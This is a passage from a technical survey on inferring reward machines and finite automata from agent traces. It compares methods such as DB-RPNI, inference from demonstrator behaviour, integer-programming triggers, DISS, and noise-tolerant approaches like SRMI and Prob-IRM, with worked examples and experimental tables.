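The smallest reward machine has two states, "toilet not visited" and "toilet visited". It predicts every reward but does not record whether the agent has the key, so an agent relying on it cannot tell whether the door will open. The smallest transition machine also has two states, "no key" and "key". Together, the two machines distinguish all three rows.

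A transition machine has a set Q of states, an initial state, a transition function Q × 2^P → Q and an output function Q × O × A → O, where O is the set of observations and A the set of actions. The reward machine has the same form but outputs numbers. In both, labels change the state, while the output depends on the state, the observation and the action.

### How DB-RPNI infers both

Since the two machines have the same form, Wu and colleagues infer both with one algorithm, DB-RPNI. The letters DB stand for "dual behaviour", because the machine receives two kinds of input:

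- An alpha input is an observation paired with an action. It produces an output but leaves the state unchanged.
- A beta input is a label. It can change the state but produces no output.

Each trace becomes one input sequence in which alpha inputs, the observation-action pairs, alternate with labels: (o₀, a₀), ℓ₀, (o₁, a₁), ℓ₁ and so on. The outputs recorded for the alpha inputs are the next observations o₁, o₂ and so on for the transition machine, and the rewards r₀, r₁ and so on for the reward machine. For both machines, the output recorded for each label is a placeholder.

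DB-RPNI then builds a prefix tree in which only labels create new nodes. Each node stores the alpha inputs that occurred there and their outputs. Two nodes are locally compatible if every alpha input they share has the same output in both. Merging and folding work as in ordinary RPNI, with local compatibility as the test for every pair of nodes.

In the example, the node for "key" cannot merge with the root of the transition machine's tree, because going up from the corridor has different results at the two nodes. It can merge with the node for "key, toilet". In the reward machine's tree, the root and "key" can merge, since sitting down earns 0 at both, but "key, toilet" must stay separate.

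Wu and colleagues also delete every alpha input that has the same output throughout the sample, and add it back to all states at the end. This saves a great deal of time and cannot change the result of a merge test, because an output that never varies cannot cause a conflict. If the sample is rich enough to meet a condition called structure completeness, DB-RPNI returns the smallest correct machine. Its running time can grow with the cube of the number of nodes in the tree.

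### The observation supplement

The two jobs can interfere with each other. Suppose the agent earns its reward simply for entering the locked room. Going up from the corridor then earns 1 with the key and 0 without it, so a reward machine needs two states. But the reward rule itself does not depend on the past. The past only affects whether the door opens, which the transition machine already tracks.

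To avoid storing this information twice, Wu and colleagues infer the transition machine first. They then replay each trace on it and attach the machine's current state to every observation, a step they call the observation supplement. "Corridor" becomes either "corridor, no key" or "corridor, key", so a one-state reward machine is enough. They prove that, if the transition machine is correct, the next supplemented observation depends only on the current one and the action.

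The smaller reward machine can no longer be understood on its own. Its outputs refer to states of the transition machine, so a reader needs both machines to find the complete conditions for a reward.

### Speed and size in the experiments

Wu and colleagues compared DB-RPNI with the integer program of Hyde and Santos and with an earlier method based on hidden Markov models. A random agent produced all the traces. The tasks had three, four and five phases, and the times are in seconds.

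| Grid | Traces | Average steps per trace | DB-RPNI | Integer program | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 104.0 |
| 4×4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 | about 5,500 | over 6,000 |
| 5×5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 | timed out | timed out |

DB-RPNI's advantage comes partly from solving an easier problem, because it receives the labels, whereas the method of Hyde and Santos also has to discover the relevant events. All the tasks were a series of phases with a reward at the end, because the hidden Markov method cannot handle other kinds of task.

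A second experiment used a random 25×25 grid. A seven-state transition machine determined which places the agent could enter, and a three-state reward machine set the rewards. Wu and colleagues ran their full method and then versions with one component removed at a time. The table gives the number of states in the inferred reward machine and the total running time in seconds.

| Version | 1,000 traces: states | 1,000 traces: time | 10,000 traces: states | 10,000 traces: time |
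|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 2 | 412 | 2 | 4,175 |
| without the observation supplement | 218 | 26,977 | 15 | 4,253 |
| without deleting constant outputs | 2 | 3,176 | 2 | 30,396 |
| without deleting harmless labels | none found | over 172,800 | 2 | 65,728 |

The complete method found a transition machine with seven states, as intended. Its reward machine has two states instead of three, probably because one of the original three is terminal and no trace shows what would follow it.

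Most of the 218 states result from greedy merging, not from the task itself. Running the two original machines side by side takes at most 7 × 3 = 21 combined states, which are enough to predict every reward without the supplement. The smallest consistent machine therefore has at most 21 states, so at least 197 of the 218 are unnecessary. With ten times as many traces, DB-RPNI produced a machine with 15 states. The supplement helped most when data were scarce, because it made the merging problem much easier.

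Wu and colleagues also gave both inferred machines to a Q-learning agent in the 25×25 grid. The agent trained for 1,500 episodes and converged to the optimal policy. They tested only this environment and reported no comparison with an agent that lacked the machines.

### Choosing between the two approaches

No published experiment compares LRM with DB-RPNI directly. Wu and colleagues left LRM out of their tests because the speed and quality of a local search depend on its settings. The two methods also suit different environments.

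DB-RPNI requires a deterministic environment. This rules out the cookie domain, where, after identical labels, a step into the green room can reveal a cookie on one run and nothing on the next. The published pseudocode would not detect these conflicting outputs, because it overwrites a node's earlier output with the later one, so anyone who uses it should add a check.

LRM can handle random events because it models only which labels can come next. It also works with very large sets of observations, such as images, because it never has to predict them. A transition machine must predict the exact next observation, which is practical only when there are few possible observations. However, DB-RPNI reproduces the recorded rewards, which LRM is not designed to do. DB-RPNI is the better choice for a deterministic log with a small set of observations, especially if someone wants to read the reward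 rule. LRM is more suitable when events are random, but its machine needs a separate check against the rewards.

Other methods model the probabilities. Deb, Cipollone and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, study environments in which a hidden automaton determines how likely each observation and reward is. Their algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, and they bound how much data it needs. They note that the approach of Toro Icarte and colleagues also applies to such environments, but without a proof that it uses data efficiently. However, Deb and colleagues' automaton describes the whole environment and counts time steps. In their T-shaped maze example, it has separate states for every cell, goal position and time step, which makes it far too large to summarize the reward rule.

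In other partially observable environments, the smallest reward-predicting memory is all an agent needs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, study a class where a hidden mode affects the rewards but never the next observation. They group modes that earn the same rewards, then split any group whose members later lead to different groups, until no more splits are needed. An agent can act optimally if it knows the current observation and which final group the current mode belongs to. In one test, this grouping reduced 216 states to 25.

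That procedure starts from a known model of the environment. Zhang and colleagues also prove that logs alone are not always enough to identify the groups, however long the logs are. They construct two environments that produce identical logs because the agent never takes the one action that would distinguish them.

The same gap can make DB-RPNI and LRM fail. If no agent in the log ever tried the locked door without the key, DB-RPNI has no evidence for separating "no key" from "key", and the door appears to be always open. Wu and colleagues collected their traces from a random agent, and Toro Icarte and colleagues began with 200,000 random steps, so both datasets included plenty of failed attempts.

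## When rewards or event labels are missing from the record

A log of another agent's behaviour, such as a robot's movements or a person's route through a building, often records what happened but not the rewards. Without its rewards, the sample X consists of the label sequences oo, co, oco and cco, and every machine fits them, even those with one state. The missing evidence has to come from the demonstrator's choices. If the log has rewards but no labels, the evidence has to come from rewards that the agent's last move cannot explain.

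### The same cell, a different action

In the successful coffee walk, the agent is in cell (4, 6) twice. The first time, it turns left towards the coffee machine. The second time, it already has coffee and goes down towards the office. The agent must therefore be keeping track of something besides its position.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) builds a method on this observation. The method assumes that the demonstrator knows the machine's current state and chooses each action based on that state and the environment's state. The learner sees the environment's states, the actions and the labels, but not the rewards or the machine.

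What the learner can know about the demonstrator is the prefix tree policy. For every environment state s and every label sequence σ that can lead there, it gives the probability of each action a:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δ*(v₀, σ)).

Here π is the demonstrator's policy, and δ*(v₀, σ) is the state the machine reaches from v₀ after reading σ. If the policy's action probabilities in some environment state differ between two histories σ and σ′, the two histories must lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. Equal probabilities don't show that the machine states are the same, because a demonstrator may act the same way in two different machine states.

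### From pairs of histories to a formula

The formula uses the same transition variables as the SAT encoding for rewards, but has no output variables. For each label, a matrix B has a 1 in row i and column j if the label leads from state i to state j. Applying the matrices for a history's labels in order gives a vector with a single 1, which marks the state reached. For each negative example, the formula requires the vectors of the two histories to have their 1s in different positions.

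If we leave out steps at which nothing happens, the first visit to cell (4, 6) has an empty history and the second has the history c. With one state, both histories give the vector (1), so the constraint fails and the search moves on to two states. The empty history then gives the vector (1, 0), and c gives the first row of its matrix. The constraint requires the first entry of that row to be 0, so c leads from state 1 to state 2.

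More visits to the same cell fill in more of the table:

- After cc the agent goes down, unlike after the empty history, so c keeps the machine in state 2.
- After o alone it turns left, unlike after c, so o keeps the machine in state 1.
- If the episode continues after a delivery and the agent turns left again, co must differ from c, so o leads from state 2 back to state 1.

The rewards in X leave open whether the agent needs fresh coffee, but we can infer that it does from its last visit, when it goes back for some.

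Here the clauses for conflicting nodes are the only constraints connecting the machine to the data, whereas in the encoding for rewards they just sped up the solver.

The solver finds the reward machine's transitions but not its rewards. Shehab and colleagues use standard inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would make the observed policy optimal. This step requires the environment's transition probabilities and assumes that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and so usually takes good actions but sometimes worse ones.

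The first step can recover the right transitions even from a clumsy demonstrator, provided that the clumsiness depends only on the environment's state and the machine's state. The reward values may then be wrong. If the demonstrator improves with practice or alternates between two routes for variety, the formula treats every such change as a change in the machine's state, so the resulting machine describes the demonstrator's habits along with the task.

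### Machines that produce the same behaviour

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. No amount of observation in that environment can distinguish them. Machines that output the same rewards for every label sequence are policy-equivalent, but some machines that output different rewards are too. For example, adding 1 to every reward does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends.

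A block-stacking experiment shows how this affects the smallest machine. The agent must build one configuration of blocks and then a second, without passing through a forbidden one. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step. Reaching the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The designers' machine has four states, including one for "succeeded" and one for "failed".

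In both of these final states, the agent's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random. The solver therefore finds a machine with three states, in which success and failure share a state. Any difference between them must lie in the rewards for entering that state, so a reader of the transition diagram would miss it. When the researchers allowed four states, more than a thousand machines fitted the same data.

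The learner only needs histories of up to |S| × u² labels, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of states in each machine. When the environment, the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side, their states can form at most |S| × u² combinations. A longer history must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the repetitions gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any pair of longer histories that would refute the candidate therefore has a counterpart within this limit.

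This limit is usually far higher than necessary. For a task of patrolling four rooms in order, it is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, but six were enough. The results below use exact policies and the rule that a label leading into a state cannot lead out of it.

| Task | Environment states | Longest history | Negative examples | Solver time in seconds | Machine found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 | the true one |
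| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 | the true one |
| Stacking | 60 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 | the true one |
| Stacking with forbidden configuration | 60 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 | three states instead of four |

Without the rule about repeated labels, the patrol task produced 168,341 negative examples and took 6.97 seconds. The hallway required longer histories because the agent has to cross it between rooms, so the last machine state is five labels away instead of three.

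### Estimating the policy from recorded runs

A log records the demonstrator's actions but not the probability of each action. For a given history and environment state, the natural estimate of an action's probability is the share of visits on which the demonstrator took it. In small samples, these shares differ by chance, which would produce spurious negative examples.

Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair only if the difference is large enough for the number of visits. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the two estimated distributions, and let ε = d/2. With |A| actions and n visits, the chance that an estimate is off by more than ε is at most (2^|A| − 2) × e^(−nε²/2). The sum of these chances for the two estimates must not exceed a limit α that the user sets.

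Suppose the agent in cell (4, 6) turns left 80% of the time before coffee and 10% after, and goes down 10% of the time before and 80% after. Then d is 1.4. With four actions and α = 0.05, the test needs 26 visits after each history. If d were 0.2, it would need 1,266. Demonstrators with strong preferences are much easier to learn from than those whose behaviour changes only slightly.

In the first stacking task, 1,000 demonstrations left 24 solutions, 5,000 left four, and a million left two, which were the true machine with its states numbered in two different ways. In the version with the forbidden configuration, a million demonstrations still left four solutions. The histories that would distinguish the remaining machines pass through the forbidden configuration. The agent acts at random after reaching it, so it seldom produces those histories.

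Some false pairs still get through. In an experiment with a simulated robotic arm that had to touch three targets in order, a million runs gave between 882 and 1,472 negative examples, depending on α, of which 1.4% to 1.9% were wrong. The ordinary formula then had no solution. A weighted MAX-SAT solver, which satisfies as many negative examples as possible instead of requiring all of them, found two candidate machines. Using the true machine to remove the false pairs gave the same two candidates, so the remaining ambiguity came from missing data, not from the false pairs.

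A formula that may ignore negative examples has a solution for any number of states, even one. The user therefore can't rely on the solver's failure to show that more states are needed, and has to choose the number of states or decide how many violations to allow.

Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to real mice in a dark maze with 127 locations. They used 200 recorded runs of 22 steps each, from mice with restricted access to water. With two states allowed, the method found one machine, in which the mice first seek water and then explore or go home. That pattern agrees with earlier studies of the same animals, but the fit is poor. On the researchers' measure, the machine's optimal policy was 2.66 away from the mice's estimated policy, while a completely random policy was 2.97 away. A three-state machine did slightly worse, at 2.71. Most locations had few or no visits, and the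 researchers had to replace the many zero probabilities with 0.05 before they could compute rewards.

### Learning the labels as well

The method still needs someone to say which cells contain coffee. Shehab and colleagues (2026) drop this requirement, so the record contains only environment states and actions. They replace the prefix tree policy with a history policy, which gives the probability of each action after each sequence of environment states.

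The new formula adds variables that assign exactly one label to each environment state, or cell. Each step along a path applies the transition for that cell's label. The solver chooses the labels and the transitions together. Two paths that end in the same cell but lead to different behaviour must still reach different machine states, so some cell along the way must have a label that changes the machine state. Cells that never need separate treatment can share a label.

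Histories of up to |S| × u² steps again suffice, given the exact policy and an upper limit u on the number of machine states. The user doesn't need to know the number of labels, because it cannot exceed the number of environment states.

In a 4 × 4 warehouse, an agent had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. With histories of up to nine steps, the solver recovered the true reward machine and gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the dangerous cells each their own label. It found 12 solutions, which differed only in their names. The solver also succeeded on the patrol task, but the task's 382,000 paths produced 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes.

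Most of these pairs are redundant, and the active extension of the method tries to find the useful ones:

1. Solve the formula with short histories, which leaves many candidates.
2. Look for two slightly longer paths that end in the same cell and that about half of the candidates send to the same machine state.
3. Ask how the demonstrator would act after each path.
4. If the answers differ, discard the candidates that sent both paths to the same state. If they agree, nothing follows.
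5. Allow paths one step longer and repeat.

For the patrol task, the active search started with 1,152 solutions from histories of up to six steps. By 13 steps, 96.6% of trials had reached the true solution, while choosing pairs at random still left 378 solutions on average. The active search needed 292,000 negative examples and took about 3,500 seconds, compared with 7,200 seconds for the full set.

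Someone with a fixed log cannot make the third step's query for a path that isn't in the log. They can still use the scoring to select recorded pairs, which would save memory. The larger obstacle is that exact paths rarely recur. Many routes share the label history "coffee", but each counts as a separate path here. At 26 visits per path, the 382,000 paths in the patrol task would require nearly ten million visits. Shehab and colleagues assume the exact policy is available and leave estimation from finite data to later work.

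### Rewards without a vocabulary of events

Hyde and Santos have the opposite gap in their record: they know the rewards but have no list of events. They treat each move as its own potential event, where a move consists of an environment state, an action and the next environment state. An integer program then decides which moves change the machine's state. For each step of each trace, it has one binary variable for every pair (i, j) of machine states, equal to 1 if the machine goes from i to j at that step. Five constraints make the result a reward machine:

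- Every step has exactly one pair (i, j).
- Every trace starts in state 1.
- Every later step starts in the state where the previous one ended.
- The same move from the same machine state always leads to the same machine state.
- The same move between the same two machine states always earns the same reward.

Like the SAT search, the program adds states until a solution exists, but it starts with two. Among machines of the same size, it picks one with the fewest hidden triggers, which are the moves that lead to a different state.

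In a small test, the coffee walk and the direct walk to the office end with the same move but earn different rewards for it, so the reward machine must be in a different state before that move in each walk. Both walks include the two moves down, so the trigger must be either the step to the coffee machine or the step back. Each solution has one trigger, so the program has no basis for choosing the first over the second. A person has to recognise from the map that the trigger has something to do with coffee.

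A trigger also covers fewer cases than a label would, since one transition on the label {coffee} covers every approach to the coffee machine. An agent that reaches the machine from a different side makes a different move, so the program needs another trace to find the trigger for that move.

Hyde and Santos ran the program inside a learning loop that added a trace only when it contradicted the current machine. The figures are approximate averages over ten runs on the office tasks.

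| Task | States needed | States found | Traces used | Total solving time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Mail to office | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Coffee and mail to office | 4 | 3.2 | 39 | 4,200 |
| Four rooms in order | 4 | 4 | 44 | 12,000 |

The agent learned to perform all four tasks optimally. In the third, it sometimes settled on one order of collecting coffee and mail, so the smallest machine for its traces left out the other order. The solving times also depend on banning cycles, as ISA does, and this ban would make the machine larger for a task with repeated deliveries.

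Rewards along the way can make inference much easier. Hyde and Santos designed Breakfastworld, an environment in which an agent cooks, eats and leaves. Cooking carries a penalty of 0.1 the first time and 0.3 the second, a well-cooked meal earns 2, and an undercooked one earns 1. Because the penalties differ, they reveal how often the agent has cooked. With these rewards, the program needed about 6 traces and 4.4 seconds. When the agent received only the total on leaving, it needed about 22 traces and 1,103 seconds. A harder version that included washing up took 154 seconds with all the rewards, but with only the total, no run finished within 100,000 seconds.

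The constraints don't depend on the demonstrator's skill, so a random agent works as well as an expert. An expert may even be worse, because the program can infer triggers only from moves that earned different rewards on different occasions. If every trace in the log succeeds, there are no such moves, so the program finds no triggers. Rewards must also be deterministic, because the program would infer a nonexistent trigger to account for a reward that varied by chance.

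### Conjecturing the missing verdicts

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) infers a DFA from one or two demonstrations without rewards or verdicts. An earlier method from the same line of research, *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, picked the most probable task from a prepared pool of candidates. DISS instead builds candidates during the search by guessing verdicts for paths absent from the demonstrations.

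In one example, a robot moves on an 8 × 8 grid with tiles for lava, water, drying and recharging. It heads for a recharging tile, but wind pushes it into water, and it then detours to a drying tile instead of taking the direct route. The detour makes sense if the direct route counts as a failure, but would be strange if the task were only to avoid lava and recharge. With the direct route as a negative example and the completed detour as a positive one, a small DFA that fits both requires the robot to dry off between water and recharging.

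DISS automates this reasoning in a loop:

1. Find a small DFA that fits the current examples. At the start, there are none.
2. Use a planner to calculate how likely the demonstrations would be if the agent were carrying out that task.
3. At each step of the demonstrations, calculate how a change in the value of the paths not taken would affect this likelihood.
4. Pick a path whose verdict, if reversed, should make the demonstrations more likely, and add it with the new verdict.
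5. Repeat, sometimes returning to an earlier set of examples in order to escape a bad guess.

The examples are only a means of steering the search. DISS judges each DFA φ by the number of bits needed to describe it and the demonstrations ξᵢ together, which Lauffer and colleagues call the energy:

energy(φ) = size(φ) − Σᵢ log₂ Pr(ξᵢ | φ).

The size depends mainly on the number of transitions between different states. The second term, the surprise, is large if an agent with task φ would rarely behave as the demonstrator did.

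Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compute the probabilities using a model of a noisy demonstrator. A successful path has value λ and a failed one has value 0, and the demonstrator favours more valuable actions without always choosing the best. λ is set so that the demonstrator succeeds with a probability that the user chooses or estimates.

Suppose the robot faces one choice between the direct route and the detour. If both count as success, each has probability 1/2, and the detour has a surprise of 1 bit. If only the detour succeeds and λ = 3, its probability is e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%, and its surprise falls to 0.07 bits. The drying rule reduces the surprise by 0.93 bits per demonstration. If adding the rule to the DFA takes 15 bits, 17 such demonstrations would justify it. A long detour involves many choices, so the reduction can be much larger, and one or two demonstrations are sometimes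 enough.

The result depends on the assumed success rate. If the user sets it too high, DISS treats accidents as deliberate and adds rules to explain them, while a rate that is too low can lead it to classify the effects of a real rule as noise. The demonstrator also has to encounter a situation where the rule applies. Without the gust of wind, the robot would have stayed dry, and its path would have contained no evidence of the drying rule.

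When Lauffer and colleagues ran DISS with sets of small DFAs, it needed fewer than 60 conjectured examples. It spent most of its time finding these examples and little time fitting automata to them, so a faster SAT solver would not help much.

Later experiments had less success with demonstrations alone. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) found that neither the demonstrations nor a written description that omitted the drying rule was enough to find the right DFA consistently. Its method combines the two. A solver finds two minimal DFAs that fit the examples so far, picks a sequence on which they disagree, and asks a language model whether that sequence is allowed. DISS supplies further examples from the demonstrations.

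The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Allowing "unsure" improved the results, because without it the model tended to answer "yes" or "no" even in cases that the description did not cover. The researchers asked the model only such questions because models from early 2024 produced seemingly random automata when asked for a whole DFA.

### What a log of successes can still reveal

Suppose a log contains nothing but the successful coffee walk, repeated many times. From labels and rewards alone, the smallest machine has one state and rewards any visit to the office. The methods in this section differ in whether they avoid this answer:

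| Method | Needs | Evidence against one state | Result for the repeated walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | states, actions, labels | different behaviour in the same cell | two states |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2026 | states, actions | different behaviour in the same cell | two states |
| Hyde and Santos | states, actions, rewards | different rewards for the same move | one state |
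| DISS | states, actions, labels, a model of the environment | a detour that a simpler task makes unlikely | coffee requirement, if it saves more bits than it costs |

An agent that always turns left before coffee and always goes down afterwards shows the clearest possible difference in behaviour. With α = 0.05, the test for negative examples accepts this difference after 13 walks, whereas even a million copies of the same rewards could not establish it.

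DISS can also recover prohibitions that no agent violated. If a decoration blocks the shortest path to the office and an agent walks around it, the detour shows that the agent is trying to avoid the decoration, even if no trace records what happens when an agent steps on it.

Behaviour is evidence of what the demonstrator believes or prefers, which may differ from what the environment rewards. If a courier always fetches coffee out of habit but would be rewarded for arriving without it, methods based on behaviour will still infer that coffee is required. Only a recorded reward for arriving without coffee could correct this error.

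## Noisy labels and random rewards

Some of the labels and rewards in a log can be wrong even when every step has both. The exact methods reproduce these errors because they must match every recorded reward.

### One wrong reward in X

The sample X contains ten recorded rewards. Changing the first reward of any of its four traces produces a clash, because each first step shares an edge of the prefix tree with another trace. If the log gives (oco, 101), for example, the first office visit earns 1 there but 0 in oo, and no machine fits. Changing any of the other six rewards leaves the sample consistent, but the smallest machine then describes a rule that does not exist:

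| Trace with the error | Fewest states | Rule in a smallest machine |
|---|---|---|
| (co, 00) | 3 | coffee counts only if another event came before it |
| (oco, 000) | 3 | visiting the office too early makes all later coffee worthless |
| (oco, 011) | 3 | picking up coffee after an office visit earns a reward |
| (oo, 01) | 2 | the office pays after any earlier event |
| (cco, 011) | 2 | picking up a second coffee earns a reward |
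| (cco, 000) | 2 | a second coffee cancels the first |

The last three errors are the hardest to notice, since they cause no clash and add no state.

In a larger log, the number of states in the minimal machine is a better sign of noise. If the rewards are correct and the labels are sufficient, this number never exceeds the size of the true machine. Random errors make it keep rising as traces are added, because a small machine cannot reproduce many unrelated mistakes.

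If each reward in the tree has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, describing the errors takes about 0.081 bits per edge. A table with n states, two labels and two rewards holds only 2n log₂(2n) bits. By this rough count, a consistent machine will typically need at least ten states for a tree with 1,000 edges and about sixty for one with 10,000, even if the true machine has two.

A simple check for noise is to infer a machine from a quarter of the log, then half, then all of it. If the minimum number of states keeps increasing, that suggests noise, though a missing event can have the same effect. The check is less reliable with RPNI or EDSM, because the order of merges can also change the size of the machine.

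### Wrong verdicts: allowing K errors

Ulyantsev and colleagues adapted their SAT encoding to samples in which up to K verdicts are wrong. Each node v with a verdict gets a variable f(v), which is true if the formula may ignore that verdict. The two clauses that enforce verdicts become:

- ¬f(v) ⇒ (x(v, i) ⇒ z(i)), for each accepted v
- ¬f(v) ⇒ (x(v, i) ⇒ ¬z(i)), for each rejected v

The solver could satisfy these clauses by ignoring every verdict, so the formula also contains a list with K places, and f(v) can be true only if v is on the list. The list must be in increasing order so that the solver doesn't search through K! arrangements of the same K nodes.

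The encoding represents the order with a variable for each place i and node vⱼ, which is true when place i holds vⱼ or a later node. For each place, these variables are true up to the node it holds and false after it. If place i holds vⱼ or a later node, place i + 1 must hold vⱼ₊₁ or a later one. With C states, the number of these extra clauses grows in proportion to C + K times the number of verdicts.

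The same idea works for rewards if each recorded reward gets its own f variable. In the sample with the faulty trace (co, 00), exact consistency requires three states. With K = 1, two states are enough, and the solutions are exactly the two coffee machines that fit the original X. With K = 2, which is one too high, one state is enough. That machine gives no reward for an office visit, so the two remaining rewards of 1 count as errors and the coffee rule is lost.

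Allowing errors also makes the search harder. Two nodes with opposite verdicts may belong to the same state, so the search can no longer use the consistency graph or its lower bound on the number of states, though it can still use breadth-first numbering.

Ulyantsev and colleagues tested random DFAs with five to ten states, using 10 to 50 strings per state and flipping 1% to 4% of the accept/reject labels. Their method was slightly faster than the best evolutionary algorithm only when there were fewer than seven states and fewer than 50 strings per state. Above 4% noise, the evolutionary algorithm was clearly better. A 2004 competition on this problem had used 10% noise.

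The SAT method, however, can prove that no smaller DFA exists, which an evolutionary algorithm cannot do. The time these proofs take grows quickly with noise. When noise rose from 1% to 2%, ruling out all five-state DFAs took four times as long on average, and ruling out all six-state DFAs took about five times as long. For seven states with 2% noise, most runs exceeded the half-hour limit.

### Random rewards: stochastic reward machines

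If the price of coffee varies, a delivery might earn 0.9 one day and 1.1 the next. Neither reward is an error, so allowing a limited number of errors is the wrong way to handle the variation. Corazza and colleagues instead define a stochastic reward machine, whose transitions are deterministic but whose outputs are probability distributions over bounded intervals. A trace fits if every recorded reward lies within ε of the mean the machine assigns to that step. The user must know ε in advance, for example from a sensor's specified tolerance.

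Suppose the deliveries in X earn 0.9 in co, 1.1 in oco and 1.0 in cco, while all other rewards stay at 0. The fewest states then depend on ε:

| Tolerance ε | Fewest states |
|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.05 to just under 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.1 to just under 0.55 | 2 |
| 0.55 or more | 1 |

With five states, every node that has an outgoing edge is a separate state, so the machine does little more than store the traces. A one-state machine assigns a mean reward of 0.55 to every office visit, regardless of coffee.

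Corazza and colleagues first consider a baseline that removes the noise before inference. Whenever a trace contradicts the current machine, the agent repeats the same trajectory until it has enough samples, averages the rewards, and passes the averages to the exact method of Xu and colleagues. With a fixed log, one can average rewards only for label sequences that occur more than once.

Their own method, SRMI, needs no repetition. It represents the mean reward for each entry of the machine's table as a real-valued variable and uses an SMT solver to find the smallest machine in which every recorded reward lies within ε of the mean for its entry. Because many values for the means may satisfy the constraints, SRMI then replays the traces and sets each mean to the midpoint between the smallest and largest reward recorded for that entry. For asymmetric noise, it uses the average instead.

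When a new trace contradicts the machine, SRMI first tries to shift the means without changing the transitions, and searches for a new machine only if that fails. Corazza and colleagues prove that the learning loop converges to a machine with the correct mean rewards, provided that the noise never hides a difference between means. Two rewards distributed uniformly over [0.1, 0.2] and [0, 1] violate this condition, since their means are 0.15 and 0.5 but a single entry can cover both when ε = 0.5. The proof also relies on continued exploration, so it does not extend to a fixed log.

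They tested the learning loop in two small environments, with ten runs per method:

- In the mining task, SRMI reached the best policy faster than the baseline, which repeated each contradicting trajectory 20 times. The exact method timed out while looking for larger and larger machines.
- In a farming task, the agent had to plant, water, harvest and sell in order. Exact trajectories seldom recurred, so the baseline never finished collecting even five samples. The exact method timed out again, while SRMI found the best policy.

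Without noise, all three methods did equally well, so the tolerance cost nothing when it was unnecessary.

### Unreliable event detection: Prob-IRM

Wrong labels are harder to handle than wrong rewards because they put the rest of a trace on the wrong path through the machine. They are also common, even with good sensors. Parac and colleagues describe a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Only two of the office grid's 108 cells have coffee, so most readings come from cells without it, and a positive reading has only a 65% chance of being correct.

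Their method, Prob-IRM, extends ISA to such data. It assumes that the verdict on each trace is correct and only the events are uncertain. It draws ten random versions of each recorded trace according to the event probabilities. A successful walk with a 65% chance of coffee becomes six or seven copies of co and three or four of o. Identical versions count as one example with a larger weight.

Prob-IRM then chooses the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of its rules plus the penalties for the examples it misclassifies. An example's penalty is proportional to its number of copies divided by the number of examples with the same verdict. The division keeps a few successes from being outweighed by thousands of failures. In the coffee walk, a machine that requires coffee incurs the penalty for o, while one that ignores coffee has shorter rules but misclassifies other examples.

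ISA adds states until every example fits. That procedure would stop too soon here, because a machine with too few states is still allowed and only incurs penalties. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start, and the score determines how many it uses. The user sets the total of all penalties, which is 3,200 by default. With totals of 100 or 200, the machines for the coffee and mail task were too simple to solve it reliably.

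Parac and colleagues ran Prob-IRM in a learning loop in the office gridworld and in WaterWorld, where an agent touches moving coloured balls in a given order. A detected event was correct with probability 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first event of each task were noisy.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | solved | much worse than without noise | never reliable |
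| Coffee and mail | solved | much worse than without noise | failed |
| Four locations in order | solved, but worse at 80% | failed | failed |
| Three balls, two orderings | solved | much worse than without noise | slower |
| Four balls in order | solved | failed, even without noise | failed |

ISA's failure on the last task may be weak evidence about how well it handles noise, because the learning loop added all contradicting traces at once and made the problem too large for its solver.

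Prob-IRM usually performed almost as well as an agent with a handcrafted machine, but its performance dropped on longer tasks. When every agent had 80% sensors, performance started to fall once the task required visiting four locations and collapsed at five, because traces without detection errors became too rare. Inference also became slower, taking 27% of the total running time on average and 75% in the worst case for the four-location task with these sensors.

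As with EDSM, high reward does not guarantee an accurate machine. In a coffee experiment with several noisy sensors, the agent did better with the inferred machine than with the handcrafted one, even though the inferred machine described the task less accurately. False detections made the handcrafted machine end episodes too early, and the inferred machine's structure delayed this.

Parac and colleagues also describe how the score can cause the method to leave out a real rule. Suppose a task is complete on reaching either A or B, the penalties for ignoring traces add up to 10, and an extra edge carries a penalty of 6. With one successful trace for each location, ignoring either trace carries a penalty of only 5, so the best machine recognises only one location. In a learning loop, new traces can make the method switch back and forth between the two machines. On a fixed log, it returns one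 of them, even though the log contains a successful trace for the other location.

The method is also limited because it treats repeated readings as independent evidence. If an agent stays in the same cell for three steps, its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 96%, although it has learned nothing new.

### Random dynamics: merging by statistical test

Sometimes the process itself is random. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) describes a coffee machine that 10% of the time makes weak coffee, which the office rejects. The same labels therefore earn 1 on most runs and 0 on the others. Both rewards are correct, and no run earns the average of 0.9. Here, two states differ in how often each reward follows the same labels.

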